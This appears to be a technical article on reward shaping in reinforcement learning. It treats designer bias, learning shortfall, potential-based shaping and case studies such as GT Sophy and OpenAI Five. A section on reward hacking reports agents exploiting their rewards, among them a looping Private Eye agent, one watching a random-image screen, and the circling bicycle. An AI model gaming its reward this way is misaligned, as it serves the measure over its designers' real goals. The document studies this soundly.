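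Suppose an untrained agent in the shooting game hits the opponent with one shot in 200. On average, each shot gains 0.005 from wins and loses almost 0.01 in fines, so the agent learns to stop firing and then gets hardly any practice at aiming. But a skilled agent that wins 60% of its games and misses five shots per game would have an expected return of 0.55, so firing with good aim is far better than never firing, even under the shaped reward. The untrained agent gives up firing because it hits less often than once in 101 shots, the rate at which wins and fines balance.

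The aiming example shows a learning shortfall, while the unused tactic at the wall shows designer bias. They can look the same because the agent avoids firing in both cases. A designer can tell them apart by writing a good policy by hand and measuring its shaped return. In the wall example, the hand-written policy scores 0.40 and the trained agent 0.50, so the reward favours the wrong behaviour and more training won't help. In the aiming example, the hand-written policy scores 0.55 and the trained agent 0. The designer can then leave the reward alone and help the agent get through the first stage, such as by starting from a policy that can already aim or by introducing the fine later.

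An early version of Lample and Chaplot's Doom agent fired constantly, since an enemy might walk into the line of fire. With a small penalty for using ammunition it kept firing, and with a large one it never fired at all. They concluded that the agent could not reliably detect enemies. If so, it could not tell a good moment to fire from a bad one whatever the penalty, and never firing may have been the best it could do under the large one. They therefore also trained the network to predict whether an enemy was on the screen. After 65 hours of training, the best agent with this addition made over four kills per death, compared with fewer than two without it.

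*MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames*, a Stanford course project, reports that penalties for acting made agents passive in another game too. The penalties suppressed exploration, and games often ran out of time. The project suggests that shaping is especially likely to distort play when a game already rewards caution, as this one did.

An agent can turn away from its task abruptly as a shaping penalty increases. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents in SafeLife, a grid world where they earn reward for tasks such as removing patterns and the designer penalizes side effects on the rest of the grid. At low settings, the size of the penalty made little difference to performance or safety. Above about 0.35, performance collapsed, and side effects soon fell to almost nothing because the agent had stopped pursuing the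 task. No setting in between gave good results on both, so a designer could not trade a little performance for a little safety by adjusting the penalty. Side effects may well matter in their own right here, so a safer and less productive agent is not necessarily a biased one.

### Timid driving

The same difficulty came up in a successful use of shaping. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent trained to race in a realistic driving simulator. In October 2021, a team of four GT Sophy cars beat four of the world's best players 104 points to 52. The training reward was a hand-tuned sum of up to eight terms, including progress along the track, a bonus for passing, and penalties for leaving the course, touching a wall and colliding with another car.

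Avoiding collisions was hardest on the fast Sarthe circuit. When Wurman and colleagues raised the penalty for any collision, the agent became "very timid". The penalty applied regardless of fault, so even careful driving could incur it, and the surest way to avoid it was to keep away from other cars. As with the wall shots, if an attempt to overtake brings an expected gain g and leads to a collision with probability q, the agent should try it only if g is greater than q times the penalty. Doubling the penalty therefore doubles the gain needed to justify an attempt.

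The researchers fixed the agent's timidity by keeping the general collision penalty moderate and adding a second penalty for collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as hitting a car from behind on a straight. Earlier they had tried to model blame more precisely, but race officials and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. The researchers do not say whether the timid agent had found the best policy for its reward or had given up on overtaking before learning to do it cleanly.

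It is also unclear how much of the timidity counts as designer bias. Racing officials can penalize a driver for contact, and people dislike racing against a car that rams them, so collisions are partly a real problem. But the rules leave much to the officials' judgement, and nobody could write down exactly how much a collision should count relative to a place gained. Wurman and colleagues relied on test drivers to judge when the balance was right.

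Rewarding progress alone also went wrong. If the car in front was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. Adding a bonus for gaining ground on opponents fixed this. The bonus was symmetrical, so the agent lost as much when an opponent gained ground on it. Otherwise the agent could have kept collecting the bonus by dropping back and passing the same car again, much as the bicycle went round in circles.

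The penalty for leaving the course, however, improved the agent's driving. When Wurman and colleagues trained agents without it on another track, average lap times rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps within the course boundaries fell from 98% to 90%.

### Why a missing tactic is hard to notice

Anyone who watches a burning boat circle a lagoon can tell within a minute that something is wrong, but an agent that never shoots at walls appears to work well. It wins half its games and wastes no ammunition, and its training curve rises and levels off as usual. The designer penalized shots at walls in the belief that they are useless, and the agent's behavior seems to confirm this.

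The loss would be easy to measure if the designer had a second agent that used the tactic. About 200 games with each agent would be enough to distinguish a 50% win rate from a 60% one at two standard errors. But training on R alone may not produce such an agent. In the earlier example, an agent trained on R for a million games won only 20% of the time. A designer who compared that agent with the shaped one would correctly conclude that the shaped reward was working well, but wouldn't learn about the tactic that both agents lacked. Retraining with a much smaller fine is a better test. If the new agent wins more often and fires more, the old fine was probably too high.

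Experts can also be unaware of useful tactics. GT Sophy's main reward was for distance covered along the track, which left the agent free to choose its own line through each corner. After racing against it, the champion driver Igor Fraga said that its lines had not been an option for human drivers "because we never realized it". When another driver, Valerio Gallo, raced against GT Sophy, his best time on one track was 114.466 seconds and GT Sophy's was 114.249. He later improved to 114.181. If the designers had rewarded the agent for staying close to the line that experts considered best, it would probably have driven well, but nobody would have learned that there were better lines.

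### Designer bias and reward hacking

People often discuss these failures as reward hacking. Van Roy uses the term broadly, for the harm that follows when an agent optimizes an inaccurate statement of what someone wants. He compares it to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold. Here the term has a narrower sense and covers only behaviour the designer did not intend.

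The agent that never fires at walls shows designer bias without reward hacking. It saves ammunition to earn its reward, as the designer intended, but the belief that led the designer to add the penalty was mistaken. The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt and cleans it up again shows reward hacking without designer bias, and the circling bicycle shows both.

Some reward hacking does not come from anyone's beliefs about good play. In the video game Private Eye, an agent trained on a reward inferred from human choices moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward included credit for almost catching the suspect. They treat this as a separate problem from confusing means with ends. Forbes and colleagues describe researchers who gave an agent in a maze a bonus for reaching situations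 it could not predict. The bonus contained no advice about how to solve the maze, but when the researchers added a screen showing random images, the agent stayed to watch it instead of doing the task.

A designer usually spots a hack by watching a video of the agent behaving strangely, and can then try to close the loophole. Marklund and colleagues warn that the agent may then find another step to repeat, which needs its own fix. The ammunition fine produces no strange behaviour to spot, because the agent is doing what the designer asked. The designer could remove the bias by rewriting the fine in the potential-based form, but would first need a reason to suspect that the advice to save ammunition was wrong.

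## Weighing faster learning against bias

To decide whether to use a biased shaping reward, the designer has to weigh the loss it causes against the loss from incomplete learning.

### Adding up the losses

Let J be a policy's expected return on the final objective R. In the shooting game, J is the chance of winning. An agent trained on the shaped reward R + F falls short of the best possible result by

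J(best policy for R) − J(policy reached) = designer bias + learning shortfall

where

designer bias = J(best policy for R) − J(best policy for R + F)

learning shortfall = J(best policy for R + F) − J(policy reached)

The equation always holds, because J(best policy for R + F) cancels when the two parts are added. For an agent trained on R alone, F and the designer bias are both zero.

Designer bias is never negative, since no policy does better on R than the best policy for R. The learning shortfall can be negative, because the agent trains on R + F while J measures success on R alone. For example, the fine for missed shots makes the agent give up shooting at walls, which lowers its chance of winning from 60% to 50%. Partway through training, an agent might still use the tactic in four games out of ten, because it has not yet learned that the fines outweigh the benefit, and so win 54% of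 its games. The designer bias is then 10 percentage points, the shortfall is −4, and the total loss is 6. Further training on the shaped reward would lower this agent's win rate toward 50%.

More often the shortfall is positive and shrinks with training, while the designer bias stays the same. Suppose the best policy wins 60% of its games, and the designer compares two agents after a short training run and again after a much longer one. The losses are in percentage points.

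| Training | Reward | Designer bias | Learning shortfall | Total loss | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | R alone | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30% |
| Short | R + F | 10 | 5 | 15 | 45% |
| Long | R alone | 0 | 2 | 2 | 58% |
| Long | R + F | 10 | 1 | 11 | 49% |

With shaping, the agent wins 15 more games per hundred after the short run but 9 fewer after the long run. The agent trained on R alone does better once its shortfall drops below the shaped agent's total loss.

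This assumes that the agent trained on R alone keeps improving. An agent that explores at random and has to open the lock with twenty choices may not earn any reward in a training run of practical length, in which case the ranking would never flip. The example also assumes that F is biased. If F leaves the best policy unchanged, the shaped agent can lose its advantage, but bias won't make it fall behind. Finally, both agents have to face the same opponents, because the chance of winning depends on the opponents.

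To choose between two rewards for a given amount of training, the designer can compare the trained agents' win rates without knowing the best policy. Each total loss is the best policy's win rate minus the agent's, so the best policy's win rate cancels when the two losses are compared. But the designer can't predict the effect of more training from this comparison alone, because more training can reduce only the learning shortfall.

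The shaped return is a poor measure of either loss. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a small strategy game with a reward of 10 for winning, 4 for each combat unit produced, and 1 for each valid attack, among other rewards, so producing three units earned more than winning. Training runs that differed only in their random seed usually ended with similar shaped returns, even when their win-loss records differed drastically. Huang and colleagues chose the best run by its win-loss record, which is an easy way to limit the damage from an imperfect shaping reward.

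### The best reward for a limited learner

If the amount of training is fixed, the reward that produces the best result may differ from the objective itself. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalize this idea using a measure of success called fitness, which corresponds to the final objective. For a given learning agent, a set of environments it might face and a set of possible reward functions, they define the optimal reward as the one that gives the agent the highest expected fitness over its whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning.

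They tested this on a simulated animal in a grid of 36 squares, which barriers divide into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and the locations vary from one animal to the next. Eating relieves hunger for one step. After drinking, the animal becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the animal is not hungry. Drinking does not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty animal cannot eat, so it has to keep walking between the food and the water.

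Each animal lived for 75,000 steps and learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of every action in every state. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave these rewards at each step:

- hungry and thirsty: −0.05
- hungry and not thirsty: −0.01
- not hungry and thirsty: 1.0
- not hungry and not thirsty: 0.5

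While the animal is hungry, which is nearly always, thirst lowers this reward by an extra 0.04 per step. Fitness does not depend on thirst, yet every reward function that beat the best one that did not use thirst included a similar penalty. For each reward, the researchers tried a range of learning and exploration rates and kept the best result, so badly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the difference.

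Given unlimited time, the animal would learn through Q-learning, from the food rewards alone, that drinking makes eating possible, so the thirst penalty would be unnecessary. With the penalty, the animal does not have to discover this in every new environment and only has to learn where the food and water are.

A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because it contained no negative rewards. The animal's initial estimates were all close to zero, so a small penalty at each step would have made the actions it had tried look worse than those it hadn't, and pushed it to explore.

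Performance peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties beat having none. Eating while not thirsty raises the reward from −0.01 to 0.5. That gain offsets about 13 steps of thirst at a penalty of 0.04, but little more than one at a penalty of 0.4. When the rewards made avoiding thirst too attractive, the animals avoided thirst but ate less.

In a second experiment, the food was in boxes, and the animal had to open a box and eat at the next step before the food escaped. The boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps, half of the animal's life, so nothing it did during that time could raise its fitness. The best reward still made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant for a hungry animal than a closed one. The animal therefore learned to open boxes while they were empty, and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. With a reward based only on fitness, it began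 learning this at step 10,000.

These experiments show that training on an indirect reward can serve the objective better than training on the objective itself, but they don't show that a designer can easily find such a reward. The search ran whole lifetimes with thousands of reward functions and compared them by fitness, which is practical on a small grid but not for an agent that takes weeks to train. A designer who guessed a thirst penalty could easily have missed the narrow useful range, and a reward fitted to one learning method may not suit another. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat choosing the agent's reward as a separate optimization problem, with success still measured by the designer's goals.

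### Accepting bias through a short horizon

Many designers accept a similar bias when they choose the discount factor γ. A lower γ makes learning easier by removing much of the noise from later events, but it can change which policy is best.

Suppose the agent in the shooting game can fire at once, with a 40% chance of winning, or walk for 60 steps to a better position, from which it wins 60% of the time. If the designer cares only about winning, the agent should walk. But at γ = 0.99, a win 60 steps later is worth only 0.55 of an immediate one, so walking is worth about 0.33 and firing 0.40. The agent therefore learns to fire at once, which lowers its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. At γ = 0.999, walking is worth about 0.57, so the discount no longer biases the agent's choice.

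A short horizon discourages every tactic that takes a long time to produce a benefit. It adds no reward or penalty tied to ammunition or good positions, so it can't mislead the agent about a particular tactic as the penalty for missed shots does.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of the horizon on OpenAI Five, their agent for the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy a building in each other's base called the ancient. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 steps for the agent. The researchers define the horizon as

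H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. They took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against the version they had started from rose as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though each increase helped less than the one before. They ran this test on an agent that was already skilled because they did not expect a beginner to plan that far ahead. This fits the table above, since a bias matters more once the agent has learned most of what its reward can teach it.

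### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five is the best-known case of a heavily shaped agent that reached the highest level of play. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 online games against the public. The project's goal was to win, but Berner and colleagues trained on a much more detailed reward to make credit assignment easier. They wrote it at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes afterwards. These were some of the main entries:

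| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 |
| Death of the agent's own hero | −1 |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 |

Destroying a barracks was nominally worth more than winning, but the researchers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that fell by 40% every ten minutes. Heroes become far more powerful during a game and earn more reward, so without this factor training would have concentrated on the later stages. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks was worth about 1.3, while a win was still worth 5. The researchers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that anything good for one side was bad for the other.

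Some reward terms offset others. For example, killing an enemy hero had a reward of −0.6 because the gold and experience from a kill already earned a large reward.

Berner and colleagues say they modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, "though the guarantees therein do not apply here." For example, a hero kept the reward for gaining gold even if it later lost the gold. The best policy for this reward may therefore differ from the best policy for winning. The size of the designer bias is unknown because nobody knows the best way to play Dota 2. The researchers think the reward probably influenced the agent's style of play.

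There is better evidence that OpenAI Five still had a lot left to learn when it beat the champions. The researchers had changed the game version, the network and other settings many times during its ten months of training. They later used about a fifth as much computing power to train a second agent from scratch with the final settings, and it won over 98% of its games against the first. If both agents were trained on the same reward, as the description of the run implies, the first could have become much stronger without any change to the reward.

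Another setting, called team spirit, let the researchers trade bias against noise directly. It determines how far the heroes on a team share their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the team average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ) · ρ + τ · ρ̄

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 5 and the other four earn nothing. At τ = 0, the first hero keeps all 5. At τ = 1, each of the five receives 1. The team's total is the same in both cases, but at τ = 0 a hero has a reason to take gold that a teammate could use better. The researchers ultimately wanted τ = 1, because the team wins or loses together. But a hero then also receives rewards for things its teammates did, which makes it harder to learn from its own actions. They found that a lower team spirit early in training gave each hero a clearer signal while it learned to fight.

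The researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which they trained an agent on wins and losses alone. They rated agents with TrueSkill, on a scale where a random player scored 0, a hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. A difference of 8.3 points corresponds to a win rate of about 80%. The agent trained on wins and losses reached 155, and the researchers were surprised that it could consistently beat the hand-written program. It needed far more experience than the shaped agent to reach a given level. It played less effectively early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end, when its actions were closer in time to the only reward it received.

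The comparison does not isolate the effect of shaping, because the win-or-lose agent also had a horizon of one hour instead of 180 seconds. The researchers had little choice, because with a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away counts for less than a millionth of an immediate one, and the agent would have had almost no reason to play the opening well. With a one-hour horizon, the same win counts for nearly half. But a longer horizon also brings in more noise from later events, which may account for part of the slower learning. A shaped agent with a one-hour horizon would have helped to separate the two effects. A small experiment also cannot show which reward would have worked better after ten months of training.

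### Strategy games with more training

Two recent projects on the browser game Generals.io show how the benefit of shaping can change with the amount of training. In the game, two players move armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. They can see only their own territory and the squares next to it.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent to imitate strong human players, then improved it through self-play, in which an agent plays against versions of itself. They added a potential-based reward for having more land, troops and castles than the opponent. An agent trained with this reward won 71.9% of its games against one trained without it. The agent trained without it had become too aggressive, spending most of its time gathering troops and attacking, and experienced players could fend it off. Because the shaping was potential-based,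 the difference reflects a shortfall in the unshaped agent's learning rather than designer bias.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more careful comparison. They trained eight agents from scratch with identical settings, four on wins and losses alone and four with a similar potential-based reward for land and troops. At first the shaped agents were slightly behind on average. After about 24 hours they led by roughly 150 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, and won 75% of direct games. After 48 hours they led by an average of 93 points and won 65% of direct games. The lead at that point varied widely between the four pairs. Two pairs were level, and in the other two the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 points.

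The loss equation predicts that the lead will shrink when the designer bias is zero and both agents keep learning. Four pairs are too few to show how fast the lead shrinks or whether it disappears.

Straka and colleagues trained their strongest agent on wins and losses alone, using about ten times as much experience. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped its two months on the public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Its games against itself averaged about 730 turns, with a single reward at the end. The researchers did not train an agent with shaped rewards for as long, so shaping might still have made the agent stronger.

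The agent did receive another kind of help: training began with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. Under the normal rules the bases are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent almost never captures one. Starting them closer made early wins likely without changing what counted as a win. All eight agents in the comparison had this help, so the 150 points are what shaping added to it. Without the closer bases, the agents trained on wins and losses might have learned very little.

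### Robots and instruments

*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a laboratory task in which an agent learns to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One version of the reward depends on the direction and size of each move. The other gives −1 for every step and 100 for reaching the target, with no guidance on which moves to make. Over five training runs with each reward, the agent learned more slowly with the second but reached the same performance by the end.

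In drone racing, the better reward depended on the course and on whether the agent had an opponent. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) compared a dense reward for getting closer to the next gate with a sparser one based mainly on passing gates and finishing laps first. They trained agents with each reward, both alone and against an opponent.

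Agents trained alone on clear courses did better with the dense reward. Their laps averaged 4.76 seconds on the simpler course, compared with 5.29 for the sparser reward, and 5.68 seconds on the harder one, compared with 6.42. The researchers then added obstacles that forced the drone to move away from a gate before reaching it. The agent with the dense reward failed every run on both courses. The agent with the sparser reward completed 98% of its runs on the simpler course but none on the harder one.

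The dense reward seems more likely to have failed because the agent never learned to fly around the obstacle than because of designer bias. The reward penalizes the drone for moving away from the gate, so the first part of the detour always lowered the reward, which would explain why the agent never learned it. But a drone that backs off by two metres and then returns regains what it lost, apart from a small effect of discounting, and earns more by reaching the next gate. The best policy for the dense reward therefore probably does fly around the obstacle. Pasumarti and colleagues also suggest that the dense reward restricts exploration. If so, the shaping increased the learning shortfall it was meant to reduce.

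The sparser reward did much better against opponents. In simulated races across all courses, the agent trained with it against an opponent won 91% of the time on average. Even on clear courses, where the dense reward worked best, this agent beat the one trained alone with the dense reward in 50 of 50 races on the simpler course and 42 of 50 on the harder one. It also learned tactics that a reward for progress leaves out. It blocked opponents, and after an opponent crashed, it lowered its average speed from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second because it no longer needed to take risks to win.

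Results with real drones were less clear, partly because each pairing flew only three races. On the simpler course, the two agents had the same average win rate against all opponents, although the agent with the sparser reward won their races against each other.

The sparser reward also covered much more than winning. The agent received 10 for passing a gate while ahead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first, with penalties for crashes and abrupt turns. A drone has to pass every gate to finish the race, so these rewards encourage required steps without specifying the route between them. The experiment supports rewarding such steps over rewarding a particular path, but it doesn't show that a drone could learn to race from the final result alone.

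## Shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

The fine for missed shots biases the agent because an agent that never fires at walls gets ahead on fines and stays ahead until the game ends. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes a way to give hints without leaving such an advantage. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping reward

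F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gets extra reward for moving to a more promising state and loses it for moving back. The theorem is that the best policies for R + F are exactly the best policies for R, whatever numbers the designer chose for Φ. With this kind of shaping, a designer's mistaken beliefs about good play can slow the agent's learning but can't change which policies are best.

### Repairing the ammunition penalty

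The designer of the shooting game may still believe that saving ammunition helps. The potential-based version of this hint sets Φ to 0.01 for every round the agent holds, and to 0 once the game is over. With γ = 1, firing a round lowers the potential by 0.01, so the penalty for firing is the same as before. The difference is that on the last step of the game, the potential drops to 0 and the agent loses 0.01 for every round it has left.

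An agent that starts with forty rounds therefore pays 0.40 in every game, however many rounds it fires. This changes the calculation for the 20 shots at the wall, which raise the chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.60:

| | No shots at the wall | 20 shots at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Old fine | 0 | −0.20 |
| **Return with the old fine** | **0.50** | **0.40** |
| New penalty for the wall shots | 0 | −0.20 |
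| New penalty for all other rounds | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| **Return with the new penalty** | **0.10** | **0.20** |

With the new penalty, the wall shots are worth 0.10, exactly their effect on the chance of winning. Picking up ammunition doesn't change the total either. The agent gains 0.10 when it finds ten extra rounds and loses that 0.10 when it fires them or the game ends.

The hint still affects learning. Firing brings an immediate penalty of 0.01, which the agent recovers only at the end of the game, through a smaller final penalty. An untrained agent encounters the immediate penalty first and tends to save its ammunition, as the designer wanted. With more experience, it learns that rounds left at the end are worth nothing.

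### Why the extra rewards cancel

The proof needs only one sum. If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

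The same sum applies from any point in an episode. An action's Q-value under a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following that policy. Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s, so their order stays the same.

Because this holds for every policy, near-best policies stay near-best. An agent whose shaped return is 0.05 below the best possible is also 0.05 below the best possible on R. Designer bias is therefore zero, and shaped returns give a fair comparison between agents, unlike those in the small strategy game described earlier.

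The theorem requires the shaping reward to use the same γ that the agent uses to discount its rewards. In a task that never ends, γ must be below 1 and the potentials must stay within fixed limits, so that the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to 0 as N grows. If γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state, and that state must have a potential of 0.

### Riding in circles

A potential that rises as the bicycle gets closer to the goal would have removed the reward for circling. The agent would earn reward on the half of each circle that leads towards the goal and lose it on the other half. Without discounting, the two would cancel, because a full circle ends at the potential where it started.

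In the earlier example of a row of positions, the designer can give the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 instead of adding 3 for each move to the right. A move to the right still adds 3 to the reward, but a move to the left now subtracts 3. Moving right and then left earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without shaping.

With discounting, a loop can earn positive shaping rewards without having any advantage over going to the goal. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, γ is 0.99, and the bicycle circles the goal at a constant distance of 100 metres. Every step earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1, which gives a discounted total of 100 over unlimited time. A bicycle that starts at the same distance and rides straight to the goal earns the same total in shaping rewards, plus the reward for arriving. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in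 Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people sometimes misstate this point. Single steps in a loop can earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total return by looping.

### The last step and the discount factor

The potential at the end of an episode is easy to get wrong. If the designer of the shooting game forgets to set it to 0, the final penalty for unused rounds disappears. An agent that finds no ammunition then loses 0.01 for each round it fires and nothing for those it keeps. This is the same as the old penalty for firing, so the agent stops shooting at walls.

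*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which shaping makes an agent prefer the worse of two end states. The first state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with a discount factor of γ, the shaped rewards for entering the two states are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and designers nearly always use a higher γ than that.

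The potential of the state in which an episode ends has to be 0. Setting the reward for the last step to 0 isn't enough, because the agent can still gain from the potential of the state just before the end. If a program stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, the last state needs a potential of 0 in that episode, even if its usual potential applies when the agent passes through it in other episodes. Without discounting, the final potential can be any number, as long as it is the same for every end state.

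Leaving the discount factor out of the shaping reward causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent uses γ = 0.99, but the designer computes the shaping reward as Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent then loses 0.01 immediately when it fires a round, but if it keeps the round, it loses 0.01 only at the end of the game, when discounting makes the loss much smaller. In a 200-step game, firing 20 rounds at the wall in the first 20 steps reduces the agent's return by over 0.15 more than keeping them. The extra chance of winning is worth only about 0.013, so the agent gives up the tactic. With the correct shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent also receives a penalty of 0.0001 per step for each round it holds, which exactly offsets the advantage of keeping rounds.

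### Other changes that preserve the best policy

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that if a shaping reward does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment and some R for which it makes the wrong policy best.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose two routes lead from one state to another, and the shaping rewards add up to 0.3 on the first route and 0.1 on the second. If the second route is better by 0.1 under R, the first still has the higher total after shaping, so the agent takes the wrong one. A designer who knows nothing about R can rule this out only by making the shaping rewards add up to the same total on every route between the same two states. The designer could then define Φ(s) as the total from some fixed state to s, and each shaping reward would be the change in Φ from one state to the next.

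Grześ argues differently, writing the return as a sum over all states and actions and weighting each reward by how often the agent takes that action in that state. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to this sum whatever the agent does. With other formulas, the amount generally depends on the agent's choices, unless the designer tunes the rewards to how actions change the state in that environment.

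A designer who knows the environment therefore has more options. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all of them. Replacing R with another reward R′ leaves the set of best policies unchanged exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a

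with equality for the actions that are best under R and for no others. E stands for the average over the possible next states, and Ψ is the optimal value function for the new reward. In other words, the designer can change the reward in any way that still makes the same actions come out best.

The old ammunition fine can meet this condition if it is small enough. Suppose the tactic at the wall works only with all 20 shots, and no other missed shot is useful. A fine of 0.004 per miss then leaves the best policy unchanged, because the tactic gains 0.10 and loses 0.08 in fines. Against a bolder opponent, the tactic might gain only 0.06, and the same fine would suppress it. The designer would need to know the tactic's value to set a safe fine, whereas the potential-based version is safe without this knowledge.

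Skalse and colleagues also describe a change that moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Suppose a shot at the wall makes the opponent retreat half the time. The designer can add 0.02 when the opponent retreats and subtract 0.02 when it stays, which leaves the expected reward for the shot unchanged. But if a new opponent retreats nine times out of ten, each shot adds an average of 0.016 in unintended reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a change can make any policy look best if the effects of every action change later. Neither potential-based shaping nor multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant has this weakness.

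### A hint as a first guess

The ideal shaping reward described earlier, the change in V* at each step, is potential-based shaping with Φ = V*. Under the shaped reward, the optimal value of every state is 0. In practice, designers have to use rough estimates of V*.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* tests such estimates on a grid. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the opposite corner, and its moves go in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the failed moves. In a second task, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depends on how many of these subgoals remain. Forbes and colleagues note that shaping made the agent learn to reach the series of goals faster.

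Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what such a hint does to the agent. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) for the action it took by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward the agent has just received, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. With shaping, r becomes r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the terms of the error can be regrouped as

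r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the error for an agent without shaping whose estimates are all higher by Φ. So if one agent receives the shaping reward and another instead starts with Φ added to its estimates, the same experience changes both sets of estimates by the same amounts. The two agents also choose actions in the same way if their selection rule uses only the differences between estimates for actions in the same state, as the common rules do.

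In the shooting game, the repaired penalty therefore has the same effect as having the agent initially assume that each round in its gun adds 0.01 to its chance of winning. Experience can correct this assumption like any other estimate. The original penalty reduces the return from firing for as long as the designer keeps it, so experience only confirms the reduction. Wiewiora's result also supports the textbook advice to put knowledge about good play into the agent's initial value function. For an agent with a table of estimates, he recommends doing this instead of adding a shaping reward.

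### Safe but slow

The theorem guarantees that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that the agent will find that policy in the available time. In the loss equation, designer bias is zero, but a bad potential can increase the learning shortfall.

If the designer gives high potentials to a large part of the map that leads nowhere, the agent explores there first and turns elsewhere only after experience has lowered its estimates for those states. If the designer gives a low potential to the only corridor that leads to the goal, the agent avoids it. When one action in ten is random and there are two directions to choose from, the agent enters the corridor about once in 20 tries until its estimates recover. Wiewiora warns that if an agent's initial estimates are too low, the time it needs to reach a goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.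 If the estimates are too high and actions have no random effects, the time grows only polynomially.

Even the ideal potential can fail if the agent's Q-values start too high or too low. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used V* as the potential for an agent crossing a 25-by-25 grid. When all Q-values started at 1, or all at −1, the agent had not learned the task reliably after 100,000 steps. With this potential, the best action has a true shaped value of 0. An agent that starts at 1 therefore overestimates every action it hasn't tried and has to try them all, some of them many times. If it starts at −1, almost any action turns out better than its initial estimate, so the agent repeats whichever one it happened to try first. Starting at 0 led to fast learning, but the agent took a long time to settle. Starting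 slightly below 0 fixed that.

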